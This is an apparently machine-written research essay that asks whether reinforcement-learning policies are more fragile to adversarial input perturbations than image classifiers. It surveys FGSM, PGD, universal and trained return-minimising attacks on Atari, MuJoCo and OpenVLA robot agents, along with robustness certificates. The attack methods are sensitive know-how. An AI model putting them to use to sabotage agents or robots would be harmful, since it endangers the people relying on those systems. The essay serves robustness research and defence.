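# Whether sequential decision policies are more fragile to input perturbations than classifiers

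## Policies, classifiers and perturbed inputs

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a label, and a policy takes in what an agent observes and returns an action. Both are functions, usually neural networks. Small, carefully chosen changes to the input can make either one return the wrong output, even when a person would not notice the changes. It is hard to settle whether policies are more fragile, because labels and actions have different consequences.

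*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known example of a small perturbation fooling a classifier. GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers shifted every input value up or down by 0.007, it labelled the image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar result for an agent playing Pong, the Atari game in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball. The researchers altered the screen image before it reached the agent, so slightly that rounding to ordinary 8-bit pixel values would have erased the change. Instead of the good move it had been about to make, the agent made a different one, missed the ball and lost the point.

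Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, describes policies as vulnerable to input perturbations "in much the same way" as image classifiers. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't establish which of the two fails more easily or with worse consequences.

### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning, the usual way of training such agents, treats a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step, the environment is in some state s and the agent takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In Pong, the state is roughly the positions and velocities of the ball and paddles, and the agent receives a positive or negative reward when either player scores.

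A policy π can be deterministic, with one action for each state, or stochastic, with a probability π(a | s) for each action. Training tries to make the return as large as possible, that is, the total reward the agent collects:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Experimenters often train with a discount and then report the undiscounted sum of rewards, as Huang and colleagues did.

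The action value, or Q-value, Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates this value for every available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

A classifier is tested on a fixed set of images, and the label it gives one image has no influence on which image comes next. A policy runs in a closed loop, where the action at each step helps determine the next observation. A wrong label is therefore a single error, while a wrong action might do no harm or might ruin the rest of the episode, depending on the agent's state at the time.

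### Changing what the agent sees

An observation perturbation changes what the agent observes but not the true state of the environment. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* with a car that plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS reading. The car steers as though it were somewhere else and may hit a wall. In their notation, an adversary ν replaces the true state s with a false one, ν(s), from a set B(s) of allowed perturbations. The agent chooses its action from π(a | ν(s)), while the environment transitions from the true s. The perturbation can therefore reduce the return only by making the agent act differently, now or later.

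That excludes some well-known attacks on agents. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, point out that an attacker usually can't edit another agent's observations directly. They instead trained opponents that beat simulated humanoid robots by moving in odd, seemingly uncoordinated ways. The robots saw their surroundings accurately, but the true state now included a strange opponent.

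The perturbation budget ε limits the size of the change, but how much change it allows depends on the norm and the input scale. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the usual choice, no input value may move by more than ε. An ℓ₁ budget limits the sum of all the changes instead, so an attacker can concentrate them on a few pixels. When Huang and colleagues attacked the Pong agent under an ℓ₁ budget, the best perturbation painted a fake ball below the real one. The same ε also represents different perturbations on different input scales. The 0.007 in the panda example is the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion of pixel values, whereas Huang and colleagues measured ε on brightness values from 0 to 1.

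Most of the attacks in this literature are white-box, meaning the attacker knows the whole network, including its weights, and can compute how its output responds to each input value. A black-box attacker lacks that access and must rely on queries, observed behaviour or a substitute network. White-box attacks suit a comparison of fragility because they get closer to the worst case, while weaker attacks can fail to reveal that a network is fragile.

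### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced with the panda. It computes the perturbation η in one step:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The loss J, which training reduces, depends on the network's weights θ, the input x and the correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether raising each input value would raise or lower the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every input value by exactly ε in the direction that increases the loss.

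Such small changes work because they add up across many inputs. If a linear function w·x has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, moving each input by ε in the worst direction changes the output by εmn. This change grows with n even though no input moves by more than ε. The Pong agent's input is four stacked frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. With ε = 0.001, the output of a linear function with that many inputs changes by about 28m, as much as if 28 pixels of average weight had switched between black and white, all in the harmful direction. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Real networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear for small changes to add up in the same way, and the success of such a crude attack is part of their evidence.

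FGSM takes little compute, but it can miss perturbations that would work. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM puts speed ahead of finding the smallest effective perturbation. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard stronger test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). PGD repeats small FGSM steps, recomputing the gradient each time and bringing the perturbation back within the budget whenever it goes over.

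### Using the same attack on a policy

FGSM needs a correct label y, but an agent isn't given a list of correct actions. Huang and colleagues assumed that the trained policy is good at its task, so they used its preferred action as the label. The attack then changes the input in the direction that makes this action less likely. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, independently did the same with another Pong agent.

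This works directly for a stochastic policy, whose output is a set of probabilities that shift a little when the input shifts a little. A DQN agent is more awkward. It always takes the action with the highest Q-value, and a tiny change to the input nearly always leaves that choice as it was, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and FGSM has nothing to follow. Huang and colleagues therefore passed the Q-values through a softmax, which turns them into probabilities:

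p(a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

The loss is −log p(a\*), where a\* is the preferred action. The softmax was used only to compute the perturbation. During play, the agent still took the action with the highest Q-value.

The arithmetic is now the same for both kinds of network, but two differences remain. First, testers usually score a classifier against labels that people supplied, so a successful attack produces a real mistake. A policy's "label" is its own preferred action, and if that action was poor, the attack may help. Second, an attacker wants to lower the return, which is not quite the same as pushing the agent off its preferred action. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, tested this on agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, over 20 simulated control tasks. Attacks on an agent's estimate of how well things were going, or on its internal picture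 of the situation, could do as much damage as attacks on its action. FGSM on the preferred action is a reasonable first test of a policy, but a policy that survives it may still fail under an attack with a different target.

### Three meanings of "more fragile"

People who call policies more fragile than classifiers can mean at least three things. They may mean that a smaller perturbation is enough to change a policy's output, that the same perturbation does more harm (measured in lost reward for the policy and lost accuracy for the classifier), or that it is harder to train a policy to be robust. A policy can be more fragile than a classifier in one of these senses and less fragile in another.

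In Pong, an attack can flip the agent's action without doing any harm. The game offers six actions, but Kos and Song checked them by hand and found only three distinct effects: up, down and nothing. An attack that replaces one "up" with the other therefore doesn't affect the agent's reward. By contrast, Zhang, Chen and colleagues constructed a three-state toy environment in which an adversary that misreports the state reduces the best ordinary policy's reward to zero. The same adversary has no effect on a policy that acts at random, which still collects some reward. Judged by how easily their outputs can be flipped, this random policy and a classifier that guesses are both perfectly robust, which is a good reason not to use that standard alone.

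Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, measure harm in two ways. "Resilience" is the fewest perturbed steps that cause the greatest possible loss, and "robustness" is the greatest loss an attacker can cause within a fixed number of perturbed steps. They tested both measures on CartPole, a task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns one point per step, up to 500. Their attacker could force the worst action at any step it chose. Three agents trained by different methods each lost about 490 points when the attacker forced an average of seven to nine actions.

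A loss of 490 in a 500-step episode means the pole fell after about ten steps, so the handful of errors made up most of the agent's actions. When Behzadan and Hsu allowed the attacker only five forced actions, the DQN agent still lost about 460 points, while the most robust of the three agents lost about 224 and so kept more than half its score. Because the attacker in these tests always succeeds in changing the action, neither number measures how large a perturbation would be needed to change it.

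The claim about training rests on different evidence. The standard defence for classifiers is adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed examples. Mądry and colleagues used it to reach over 89% accuracy under their strongest attacks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on the harder photographs of CIFAR-10. The method clearly helps, though the problem is far from solved. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that applying it naively to agents often makes training unstable or gives little protection against strong attacks. In one earlier attempt they cite, adversarial training on Pong raised the score under attack from −21, the worst possible, to −5, on a scale that goes up to +21.

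Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*. With a classifier, the trainer can set one attack strength for the whole dataset and adjust it as the network improves. But an agent under too strong an attack may never reach the reward, which leaves it nothing to learn from. They give the example of an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. On open ground, the agent can recover even if an attacker hides almost everything from it, but the same attack on the bridge makes crossing virtually impossible, however long the agent trains. The agent can learn to take another route if one is nearly as good, but if the bridge is the only way, the attack there has to be weak enough to leave some chance of getting across.

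The bridge example also shows how a policy whose actions are easier to change could still do better under perturbation. Suppose tiny perturbations change one policy's action in open ground, where nearly any action will do, but not on the bridge. Suppose they change a second policy's action only on the bridge. The first policy still reaches its destination, even though its action is far easier to change, while the second falls off the bridge.

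Policies might be more fragile than classifiers because their errors can accumulate, since a wrong action leaves the agent in an unintended state from which it must make its next decision. They might instead be less fragile because the agent gets a new observation at every step and can correct its mistakes, and a single wrong action is rarely fatal. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) take this second view in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*.

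## Matching the size of the perturbation and the strength of the attack

A tiny perturbation that makes an agent play badly is weak evidence that policies in general are more fragile than classifiers, unless a classifier would withstand a perturbation of the same size found by an equally strong attack. This is hard to check from the published experiments because researchers usually chose perturbation sizes and attacks to suit one kind of network or the other.

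### The Atari experiments

Huang and colleagues trained agents on four Atari games (Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Chopper Command) with three algorithms: DQN, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). TRPO limits how much the policy can change in one training update, and A3C trains the policy alongside an estimate of how much reward to expect from each state. Both produce stochastic policies. All the agents had the same network architecture and the same 84 × 84 × 4 input, so a difference between algorithms can't come from network size or input format.

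For each game and algorithm, the researchers trained five policies from different random starting weights and kept up to three that came within 80% of the best score. In some cases, such as A3C on Seaquest, only one policy qualified. Each reported score is an average over ten episodes, so the samples are small.

They attacked with FGSM under the ℓ∞, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ norms, the last of which limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. To make the three comparable, they set each limit to the size the change would have if all d input values moved by exactly ε, which is ε for ℓ∞, ε√d for ℓ₂ and εd for ℓ₁.

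In many cases, an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more. The DQN policies were the most susceptible, especially to ℓ∞ attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, perhaps because their best actions often have nearly equal values. At the same ε, the ℓ₁ attack lowered scores the most.

Huang and colleagues plotted these results as curves of score against ε. The curves don't show the smallest perturbation that would change the action in a particular frame, which is the quantity most directly comparable with the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's label.

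### What ε = 0.001 amounts to

An ordinary 8-bit image has 256 brightness levels, so one step on a scale from 0 to 1 is 1/255, or about 0.004. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of a step, so rounding erases it. An attacker can only use a change this small by writing directly into the numbers that the network receives. At this size, the experiment measures the network's sensitivity as a mathematical function, and a practical attack would need a larger change.

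The same ε also gives different totals on inputs of different sizes:

| Input | Number of values, d | ℓ₂ size if every value moves by 0.001 | ℓ₁ size if every value moves by 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Atari frames, 84 × 84 × 4 | 28,224 | 0.168 | 28.2 |
| Colour photograph, 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 | 0.388 | 150.5 |
| CIFAR-10 image, 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 | 0.055 | 3.1 |

Budgets that match in one norm therefore differ in another. If the Atari figure of 0.168 is used as an ℓ₂ budget and spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, each value changes by 0.003, three times as much as in the Atari frames. Spread over the large photograph, the same budget changes each value by only 0.0004. Matching ℓ₂ budgets gives the CIFAR-10 classifier a harder test than matching ℓ∞ budgets, and neither choice is obviously right.

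Reported ℓ₂ noise levels can also be misread. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give levels from 0.001 to 0.014 for their Atari attacks. Their formula for each attack step contains a factor of √d, so these are probably sizes per pixel, as in Huang and colleagues' convention. If so, a level of 0.012 is a total ℓ₂ change of about 2, and reading 0.012 as the total would understate the change by a factor of 168.

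### Classifiers at similar budgets

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked image classifiers with FGSM. At ε = 0.25 on the MNIST digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, and at ε = 0.1 on a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, another misclassified 87%. Both budgets are much larger than 0.001, but this doesn't establish that classifiers are less fragile, because smaller perturbations might have worked as well. MNIST digits are also almost pure black and white, so small changes in brightness disturb them less than they disturb photographs. For the panda, which is a photograph, 0.007 was enough.

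Stronger attacks narrow the gap further. Undefended ImageNet classifiers typically lose nearly all their accuracy to iterative white-box attacks with a budget of 1/255. A single-step attack halved many Atari scores with about a quarter of that budget, but a halved score isn't the same amount of damage as a near-total loss of accuracy.

Tekgul and Marchal (2021) provide a closer match in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, where they tried one of their attack methods on both kinds of network. They trained agents on Pong, Breakout and Freeway with DQN and with two algorithms that produce stochastic policies, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and advantage actor-critic (A2C). At ε = 0.01, FGSM lowered the DQN agent's score from 21 to −21 on Pong and from 34 to 0 on Freeway, while random noise of the same size had little effect.

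They also tested universal perturbations, in which the attacker computes one pattern in advance and adds it to every input. The best of these patterns cut every agent's score by more than half once ε reached 0.004. A simpler method, which averages gradients over multiple inputs, also lowered the Pong agent's score to −21 at ε = 0.01. Tekgul and Marchal then used the averaging method on VGG-16, a standard ImageNet classifier. With a budget of 10 on a scale of about 250, or roughly 0.04, it changed the label of at most 30% of the images. Earlier researchers had reported that the better method changed 78%.

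So the agent lost every point under a pattern a quarter as strong as the classifier's, while most of the classifier's labels stayed the same. This seems to be good evidence that policies are more fragile, but the result might depend on how varied the inputs are. Tekgul and Marchal point out that successive frames of an Atari game are strongly related and that one episode is much like another, so a pattern that works on one frame has a good chance of working on the next. Two ImageNet photographs may have nothing in common. A classifier that had to label only screens from Pong could be just as easy to fool with a single pattern.

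We can't tell from these figures whether policies fail under smaller perturbations than classifiers do. Both can fail when the input changes by less than a person could see, and differences between the experiments could explain the differences in their reported perturbation limits.

### What else has to match

The network in the Atari experiments was far smaller than VGG-16, and each copy learned from the screens of a single game, while VGG-16 learned from more than a million varied photographs. If the Atari network fails at a smaller ε than VGG-16, the cause may be its size or its narrow training rather than its being a policy.

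An Atari agent also chooses its action from the last four frames, which it keeps in memory. FGSM changes all four at every step. As Tekgul and Marchal note, the attacker then has to rewrite frames that the agent has already stored, which assumes a lot of access. An attacker who can change only the newest frame can alter only a quarter of the input values at each step, although each altered frame remains in the input for the next three decisions.

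Even that restricted attacker can greatly lower an agent's score. Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, attacked a Pong agent by moving the ball or one of the paddles by one pixel in the newest frame. They report the size of this change as ε = 0.013, and it survives rounding to 8 bits. After the attack had been trained for 500 episodes, the agent's score was close to the lowest possible.

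Experimenters also need to match the number of attack steps and decide how often the attacker may act. A policy tested with single-step FGSM will look too robust compared with a classifier tested with PGD, a stronger multi-step attack. Some attacks on policies perturb every frame, while others perturb only the frames where the attacker expects the most effect. A classifier test attacks each image once and scores it separately, whereas attacking every frame of a game gives the attacker hundreds or thousands of chances to lower a single score.

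A cleaner experiment would train two copies of the same network, one to play a game and the other to label each game screen with the action that a good player would take. The experimenter would then run the same iterative attack on both copies, using the same screens, and count how often each copy's output changed. Any difference between the counts would come from how the copies were trained, because their inputs, architecture and possible outputs would be identical.

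### Attacks that aim at the wrong thing

Even with all of that matched, the policy may face an easier test, because an attack can change the action an agent chooses without lowering its return.

Qiaoben and colleagues use an agent on a small grid to show that an attacker who always pushes the agent off its preferred action can fail to do the most harm. One exit gives a reward of 1 and another gives −1. The best and worst routes pass through the same cell, and on both the agent moves right from there. This attacker prevents that move, and so steers the agent away from the −1 exit. To do the most harm, an attacker has to leave the agent alone at that cell and mislead it later.

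Choosing when to interfere, and towards which action, is itself a sequential decision problem. Russo and Proutiere write it out as an MDP for the attacker. The attacker's "action" in state s is the false observation ŝ that it shows the agent, so from the attacker's side the environment moves with probability

P(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σ_a π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a)

and the attacker's expected reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed:

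−Σ_a π(a | ŝ) r(s, a)

The agent is now part of the attacker's environment, so any algorithm that can train an agent can also train an attacker. The optimal policy in the attacker's MDP is the most damaging attack possible within the budget. An attack that uses only the agent's present action or its ordinary Q-values is a first-order approximation, because it does not account for the attacker's ability to perturb the next input too.

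Russo and Proutiere compared a gradient attack with trained attackers on MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill and loses a point for every step. Without an attack, the agent scored −103.4 on average. A gradient attack with ε = 0.05 reduced this to −134.6, and an attacker trained to minimise return reduced it to −163.2. Using the gradient to guide the attacker's exploration during training lowered the score further, to −173.6. The best trained attack lowered the agent's score by about 70 points, compared with 31 for the gradient attack.

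*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) shows, in a two-state example with no neural network, that poor search alone does not explain why the gradient attacks did worse. The attackers in the example change the agent's action probabilities directly, within a fixed distance, so each can achieve exactly what it aims for. Three common aims are to make the best action less likely, make the worst action more likely, and change the probabilities as much as possible. None of these aims led to the change that gave the lowest return.

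The gap is wider on simulated robots. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained attackers in the same way against PPO agents that make jointed bodies walk or run. They compared them with an attack that makes the action as different as possible at each step. Both attacks had the same budget, and the scores are averages over 50 episodes:

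| Simulated robot | ε (ℓ∞) | No attack | Greatest change of action at each step | Attack trained to minimise return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 1,410 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 1,759 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 1,836 | −660 |

The Ant agent kept about 30% of its score under the step-by-step attack. Under the trained attack its score went below zero, because it was moving in the wrong direction. The comparison favours the trained attack somewhat, since Zhang and colleagues tried several settings for it and report the one that did the most harm. The ε values also aren't comparable to the Atari ones, because the Ant agent observes 111 numbers rather than pixels.

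On Atari, Qiaoben and colleagues first trained a separate policy to score as badly as possible, then perturbed the victim's observations to make it act like that policy. A DQN agent that normally scored 509 on Space Invaders scored 0 under this attack. They also tested the same agent against Huang and colleagues' kind of attack, which only pushes the agent off its preferred action. The agent scored 79.5 under the one-step version and 171.8 under the ten-step version.

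The stronger search did less harm, and the same thing happened with A2C agents on Q\*bert, Space Invaders and BeamRider. These are averages over only five episodes, and the scores vary a lot, but the pattern makes sense if an attack can be better at changing the agent's action without being better at lowering its score. A classifier is scored on its labels, so an attack that is better at changing correct labels is also better at lowering the score.

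Experiments that borrow their attacks from classification therefore tend to understate how much reward a policy can lose. They are still useful for measuring how small a perturbation can be and still change a policy's output, because an attack on the present action is the right counterpart to an attack on a label. A return-minimising attack measures damage, and part of that damage comes from the task. An attacker has more to exploit when a body can fall over or run backwards than in a game where the worst outcome is a lost point.

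### Robot policies at 4/255

Newer policies are much larger, and many include networks first trained on enormous image collections. OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs the movements of a robot arm. In *ADVLA*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025) attacked OpenVLA in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, with 500 trials in each of four task groups.

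Without an attack, the robot failed 23.5% of trials on average. Random noise raised that to about 25% at most. The basic attack raised it to 39% at a perturbation size of 2/255, 91% at 4/255 and 100% at 8/255. Changing less than a tenth of the image at 4/255 worked about as well as changing all of it.

These three figures overstate the effect of the budget, because the number of attack steps also increased with it, from two to four to eight. With the budget held at 4/255, increasing the steps from four to six raised the robot's failure rate from 91% to 100%.

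A perturbation of 2/255, or about 0.008, harmed the robot less than the Atari agents were harmed in Tekgul and Marchal's tests. The robot's success rate fell from 76.5% to about 61%, while one fixed pattern half as large cut every Atari agent's score by more than half. This is not clear evidence of progress, because the attack on the robot took only two steps and the attackers had access only to the part of the model that processes images, not to the part that chooses the actions. A longer attack with full access might well have done as much harm as in the Atari games.

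### Whether the weakness has the same source

The attack on OpenVLA worked by distorting the output of its image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which are general-purpose vision networks. In that case, at least, the failure started in the same kind of network that an image classifier uses.

Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, looked for a common source of adversarial vulnerability in Atari agents. One explanation of adversarial examples in classifiers is that images contain "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Training a network only for accuracy does nothing to stop it from using them. If policies also rely on such features, a perturbation that works in one situation should work in many others.

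Korkmaz picked a random frame, computed a small change that would alter the agent's action there, and added a change in the same direction to every frame of a different episode. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. Korkmaz scored impact from 0 (no loss) to 1 (as bad as choosing the worst action at every step). Across six games, a single direction computed this way had an impact of 0.52 to 1.0, while noise never exceeded 0.08. Directions taken from a different game had an impact of 0.31 to 0.99, and some also worked on agents trained to resist attacks.

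In JamesBond, the single direction did far more harm than a fresh perturbation computed for every frame (0.61 against 0.10). The single direction kept pushing the agent towards the same action, so the agent could no longer jump far enough to clear the obstacles, whereas the fresh perturbations pushed it towards a different action each time. This is another case where changing the action at every step was a poor way to lower the score.

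The evidence for shared features is suggestive but uneven. When Korkmaz computed the directions by a second method, those taken from another game had no more effect than noise in three of the six games. The agents also learned by the same algorithm from similar-looking screens, which could by itself produce shared weaknesses. Since Korkmaz attacked no classifiers, the link to them is an analogy. Huang and colleagues give it some support, because they found that perturbations computed for one policy often also harmed another policy trained on the same game, even one trained with a different algorithm. Classifiers trained on the same task share weaknesses in much the same way.

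Policies can have a second weakness that doesn't come from neural networks. Zhang and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it with an agent on a grid that contains traps. They computed the agent's best action for each cell exactly and stored the answers in a table. An attacker who could report a neighbouring cell in place of the true one still made the agent run into a trap repeatedly.

Researchers usually choose ε for an image classifier so that the perturbation wouldn't change the label a person would give the image, so one answer is correct for every allowed perturbation. But two neighbouring grid cells beside a trap can require different actions. If the attacker can make either cell look like the other, no rule based only on the current observation can be right in both. A policy with memory can do better, because earlier observations help it work out where it is. Zhang and colleagues computed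 such a policy for the same grid, with eight internal memory states, and it collected nearly the full reward under the same attack.

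## Comparing lost reward with lost accuracy

Even when an experimenter matches the perturbations and attacks, the results for a classifier and a policy are in different units. Accuracy is the fraction of inputs labeled correctly, with each input scored separately. Return is a sum of rewards that depend on one another and can differ in size. The game's designer chose those sizes, so a return of 300 means little until we know what good and bad players score.

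Expressing lost reward as a percentage doesn't make it comparable to lost accuracy. Suppose an attack lowers a Pong agent's average score from 21 to 0. The agent has lost 100% of its score, although two equally good players would also average 0. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so the agent has lost 21 of a possible 42 points, or 50% of the range. An attack that halves the score, from 21 to 10.5, removes only a quarter of the range. A classifier can't lose more than 100% of its accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues' trained attack reduced the Ant robot's score by 115%, to below zero.

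Adding ten points to the reward at every step of a fixed-length game doesn't change the best policy, but it makes a given drop in score a smaller percentage of the total.

### From changed actions to lost return

An identity known as the performance difference lemma connects changed actions to lost return. Let π be the agent's ordinary policy. The state value V^π(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows π and nobody perturbs its observations. In terms of V^π, the action value is

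Q^π(s, a) = E[r + γV^π(s′)]

Now let an attacker perturb the observations. Write s₀, s₁, s₂, … for the states the agent passes through under attack, and a₀, a₁, a₂, … for the actions it takes there. Without the attack, it could have expected a return of V^π(s₀). That value also equals a sum along the perturbed path:

V^π(s₀) = Σ_t γ^t [V^π(s_t) − γV^π(s_{t+1})]

The second part of each term cancels the first part of the next, so only V^π(s₀) is left. (Nothing remains at the far end, because the value is zero once the episode is over, or discounting shrinks it to nothing.) Subtracting the rewards that the agent collected under attack gives the loss:

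lost return = E Σ_t γ^t [V^π(s_t) − r_t − γV^π(s_{t+1})]

On average, r_t + γV^π(s_{t+1}) equals Q^π(s_t, a_t), by the definition of the action value. Therefore

lost return = E Σ_t γ^t [V^π(s_t) − Q^π(s_t, a_t)]

where the expectation runs over the perturbed trajectory.

If the agent always takes the same action in a given state, the bracket is zero whenever the perturbation leaves that action unchanged. The lost return then depends on how often actions change, how much each change reduces the return, and which states the agent reaches under attack. The loss from a change is how much lower the agent's return would be if the attacker stopped immediately afterwards, since later changes have their own terms in the sum. This loss can be negative if the agent's usual action was poor.

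In Pong, a missed ball can reduce an agent's return by 1 point or by 22, depending on the score. A game ends when either player reaches 21 points. Suppose that γ = 1, that the agent wins every point when it isn't attacked, and that an attacker makes it miss 21 balls in a row. Each of the first 20 misses reduces the return by one point, because the agent could still win the next 21 points. The last miss, at 0–20, reduces it by 22, because the agent loses a point and the game ends before it can win 21 more. These losses add up to 42, the drop in return from 21 to −21.

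A classifier fits the same formula if we treat each image as an episode that lasts one step. The reward is 1 for the right label and 0 otherwise, and the test set fixes which states come up. Each change from right to wrong lowers the total reward by 1, and each change from wrong to right raises it by 1. Lost accuracy therefore depends only on how many answers change in each direction, while lost return also depends on how much reward each changed action loses and which states the policy visits.

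The identity is exact, but its terms are hard to measure. They require the true values of the ordinary policy in states that may occur only under attack, where a network's own estimates could be far off. With a simulator, an experimenter could estimate these values by saving the state, switching off the attack and running the ordinary policy many times after each action. Published experiments usually report only the total loss, sometimes with the rate of changed actions, which makes it hard to explain why two experiments disagree.

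### Does an attack beat random noise?

Two early experiments disagree about whether a computed perturbation harms an agent more than random noise does. Kos and Song trained an A3C agent to play Pong from a single greyscale frame of 42 × 42 pixels, a sixteenth as many input values as in Huang and colleagues' experiments. They perturbed every frame with either FGSM or random noise drawn uniformly between 0 and a maximum β for each pixel. Noise had little effect on the score with β up to 0.02 but lowered it severely with β of 0.05 or more. FGSM succeeded at much smaller sizes, with ε between 0.001 and 0.005.

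Kos and Song describe FGSM as "an order of magnitude" more effective than random noise in their introduction and "orders of magnitude" more effective in their results. FGSM's advantage depends partly on how we measure the size of a perturbation. FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε, whereas random noise moves most pixels by less than β. The root-mean-square change per pixel, which corresponds to the ℓ₂ norm, is β/√3 for the noise. By that measure, noise of about 0.012 did little harm, while FGSM was already effective at 0.001. The ratio is therefore at least about eleven, and it could be much larger, since Kos and Song report no FGSM results below 0.001.

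Zhao and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion with a black-box attack. Their attacker can only watch the agent play and has no access to its training environment. They recorded 500 episodes and trained a network to predict the agent's next action from its recent observations and actions. The predictions were right 97% of the time in Pong, 93% in CartPole and 86% in Space Invaders. They then computed FGSM and PGD perturbations against this network and added them to the real agent's inputs.

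The CartPole agents were trained with DQN, A2C and Rainbow, an algorithm that adds several improvements to DQN. At the same ℓ₂ size, FGSM and PGD changed all three agents' actions more often than Gaussian noise did, but lowered the reward hardly any more. In Pong and Space Invaders, noise also lowered scores about as much as the computed attacks did. The results varied widely over the 20 runs in each test, so the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for FGSM.

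Zhao and colleagues rightly recommend random noise as the baseline for any attack on an agent. They also claim that earlier attacks had only marginally outperformed noise, but Kos and Song's results contradict that.

The attacker's access is a better candidate for explaining the disagreement than the choice of game or measure. Neither of those can explain it alone, because both groups tested Pong and judged the attacks by the agent's score. Kos and Song computed the gradient of the network they were attacking, whereas Zhao and colleagues had only an imitation of the agent. The imitation had learned from the agent's preferred actions, so it was a poor guide to what would make the agent act differently. Zhao and colleagues found that their attacks weakened over time, probably because the agent was entering states that the imitation had never seen.

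Tekgul and Marchal's later white-box tests on Pong also suggest that the attacker's access to the model explains why Zhao and colleagues found a weaker effect. In the white-box tests, FGSM did far more harm than random noise of the same size. Both studies attacked a DQN agent in Pong, so the training algorithm is probably not the reason for the difference.

But access doesn't explain why noise did so much damage in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. They report that an ℓ₂ change of 0.8, or about 0.01 per pixel over an 84 × 84 frame, was enough to make their Pong agent fail. They also report that all the methods performed similarly, so noise of roughly that size must have been harmful. Kos and Song's agent and Tekgul and Marchal's agent both tolerated about as much noise. Perhaps Zhao and colleagues' agent was unusually sensitive to noise, or perhaps Gaussian noise, which changes a few pixels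 by a large amount, is worse for a Pong agent than uniform noise. Testing one agent with both kinds of attack and both kinds of noise would show which explanation is right.

The measure does matter in CartPole, where FGSM clearly beat noise at changing actions but not at reducing reward. This is consistent with the lemma if the extra changes came at moments when they had little effect on reward. A push in the wrong direction may not matter if the agent can correct it with the next push. Zhao and colleagues also tried to change an action several steps later by perturbing a single frame, and the agent often followed a different path with little harm to its score.

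### Guarantees for each action or for the whole episode

Researchers face the same choice of measure when they try to prove that a system is robust. A robustness certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget can do more than a stated amount of harm. For a classifier, the certificate usually guarantees that the label of one image stays the same.

The obvious way to extend this to an agent is to certify its action at every step, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues did in 2020. If the certificate holds throughout the episode, every bracket in the lemma is zero and the return can't fall. But Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) point out in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* that if the certificate fails at even one step, there is no useful guarantee for the total reward. In Pong, it could fail while the ball is moving away from the paddle, when almost any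 action would do.

Kumar and colleagues certify the total reward instead and let individual actions change. Their attacker has one budget, B, for the whole episode and can divide it among the steps in any way:

√(‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + …) ≤ B

Here ε_t is the perturbation at step t, and ‖ε_t‖ is its ℓ₂ size. The agent defends itself by adding fresh Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to each observation before it chooses an action. Suppose this noisy agent reaches a certain target return with probability p when nobody attacks it. Under any attack within the budget, the probability that it reaches the target is still at least

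Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If p is 95%, the guarantee is 74% when B = σ and 36% when B = 2σ.

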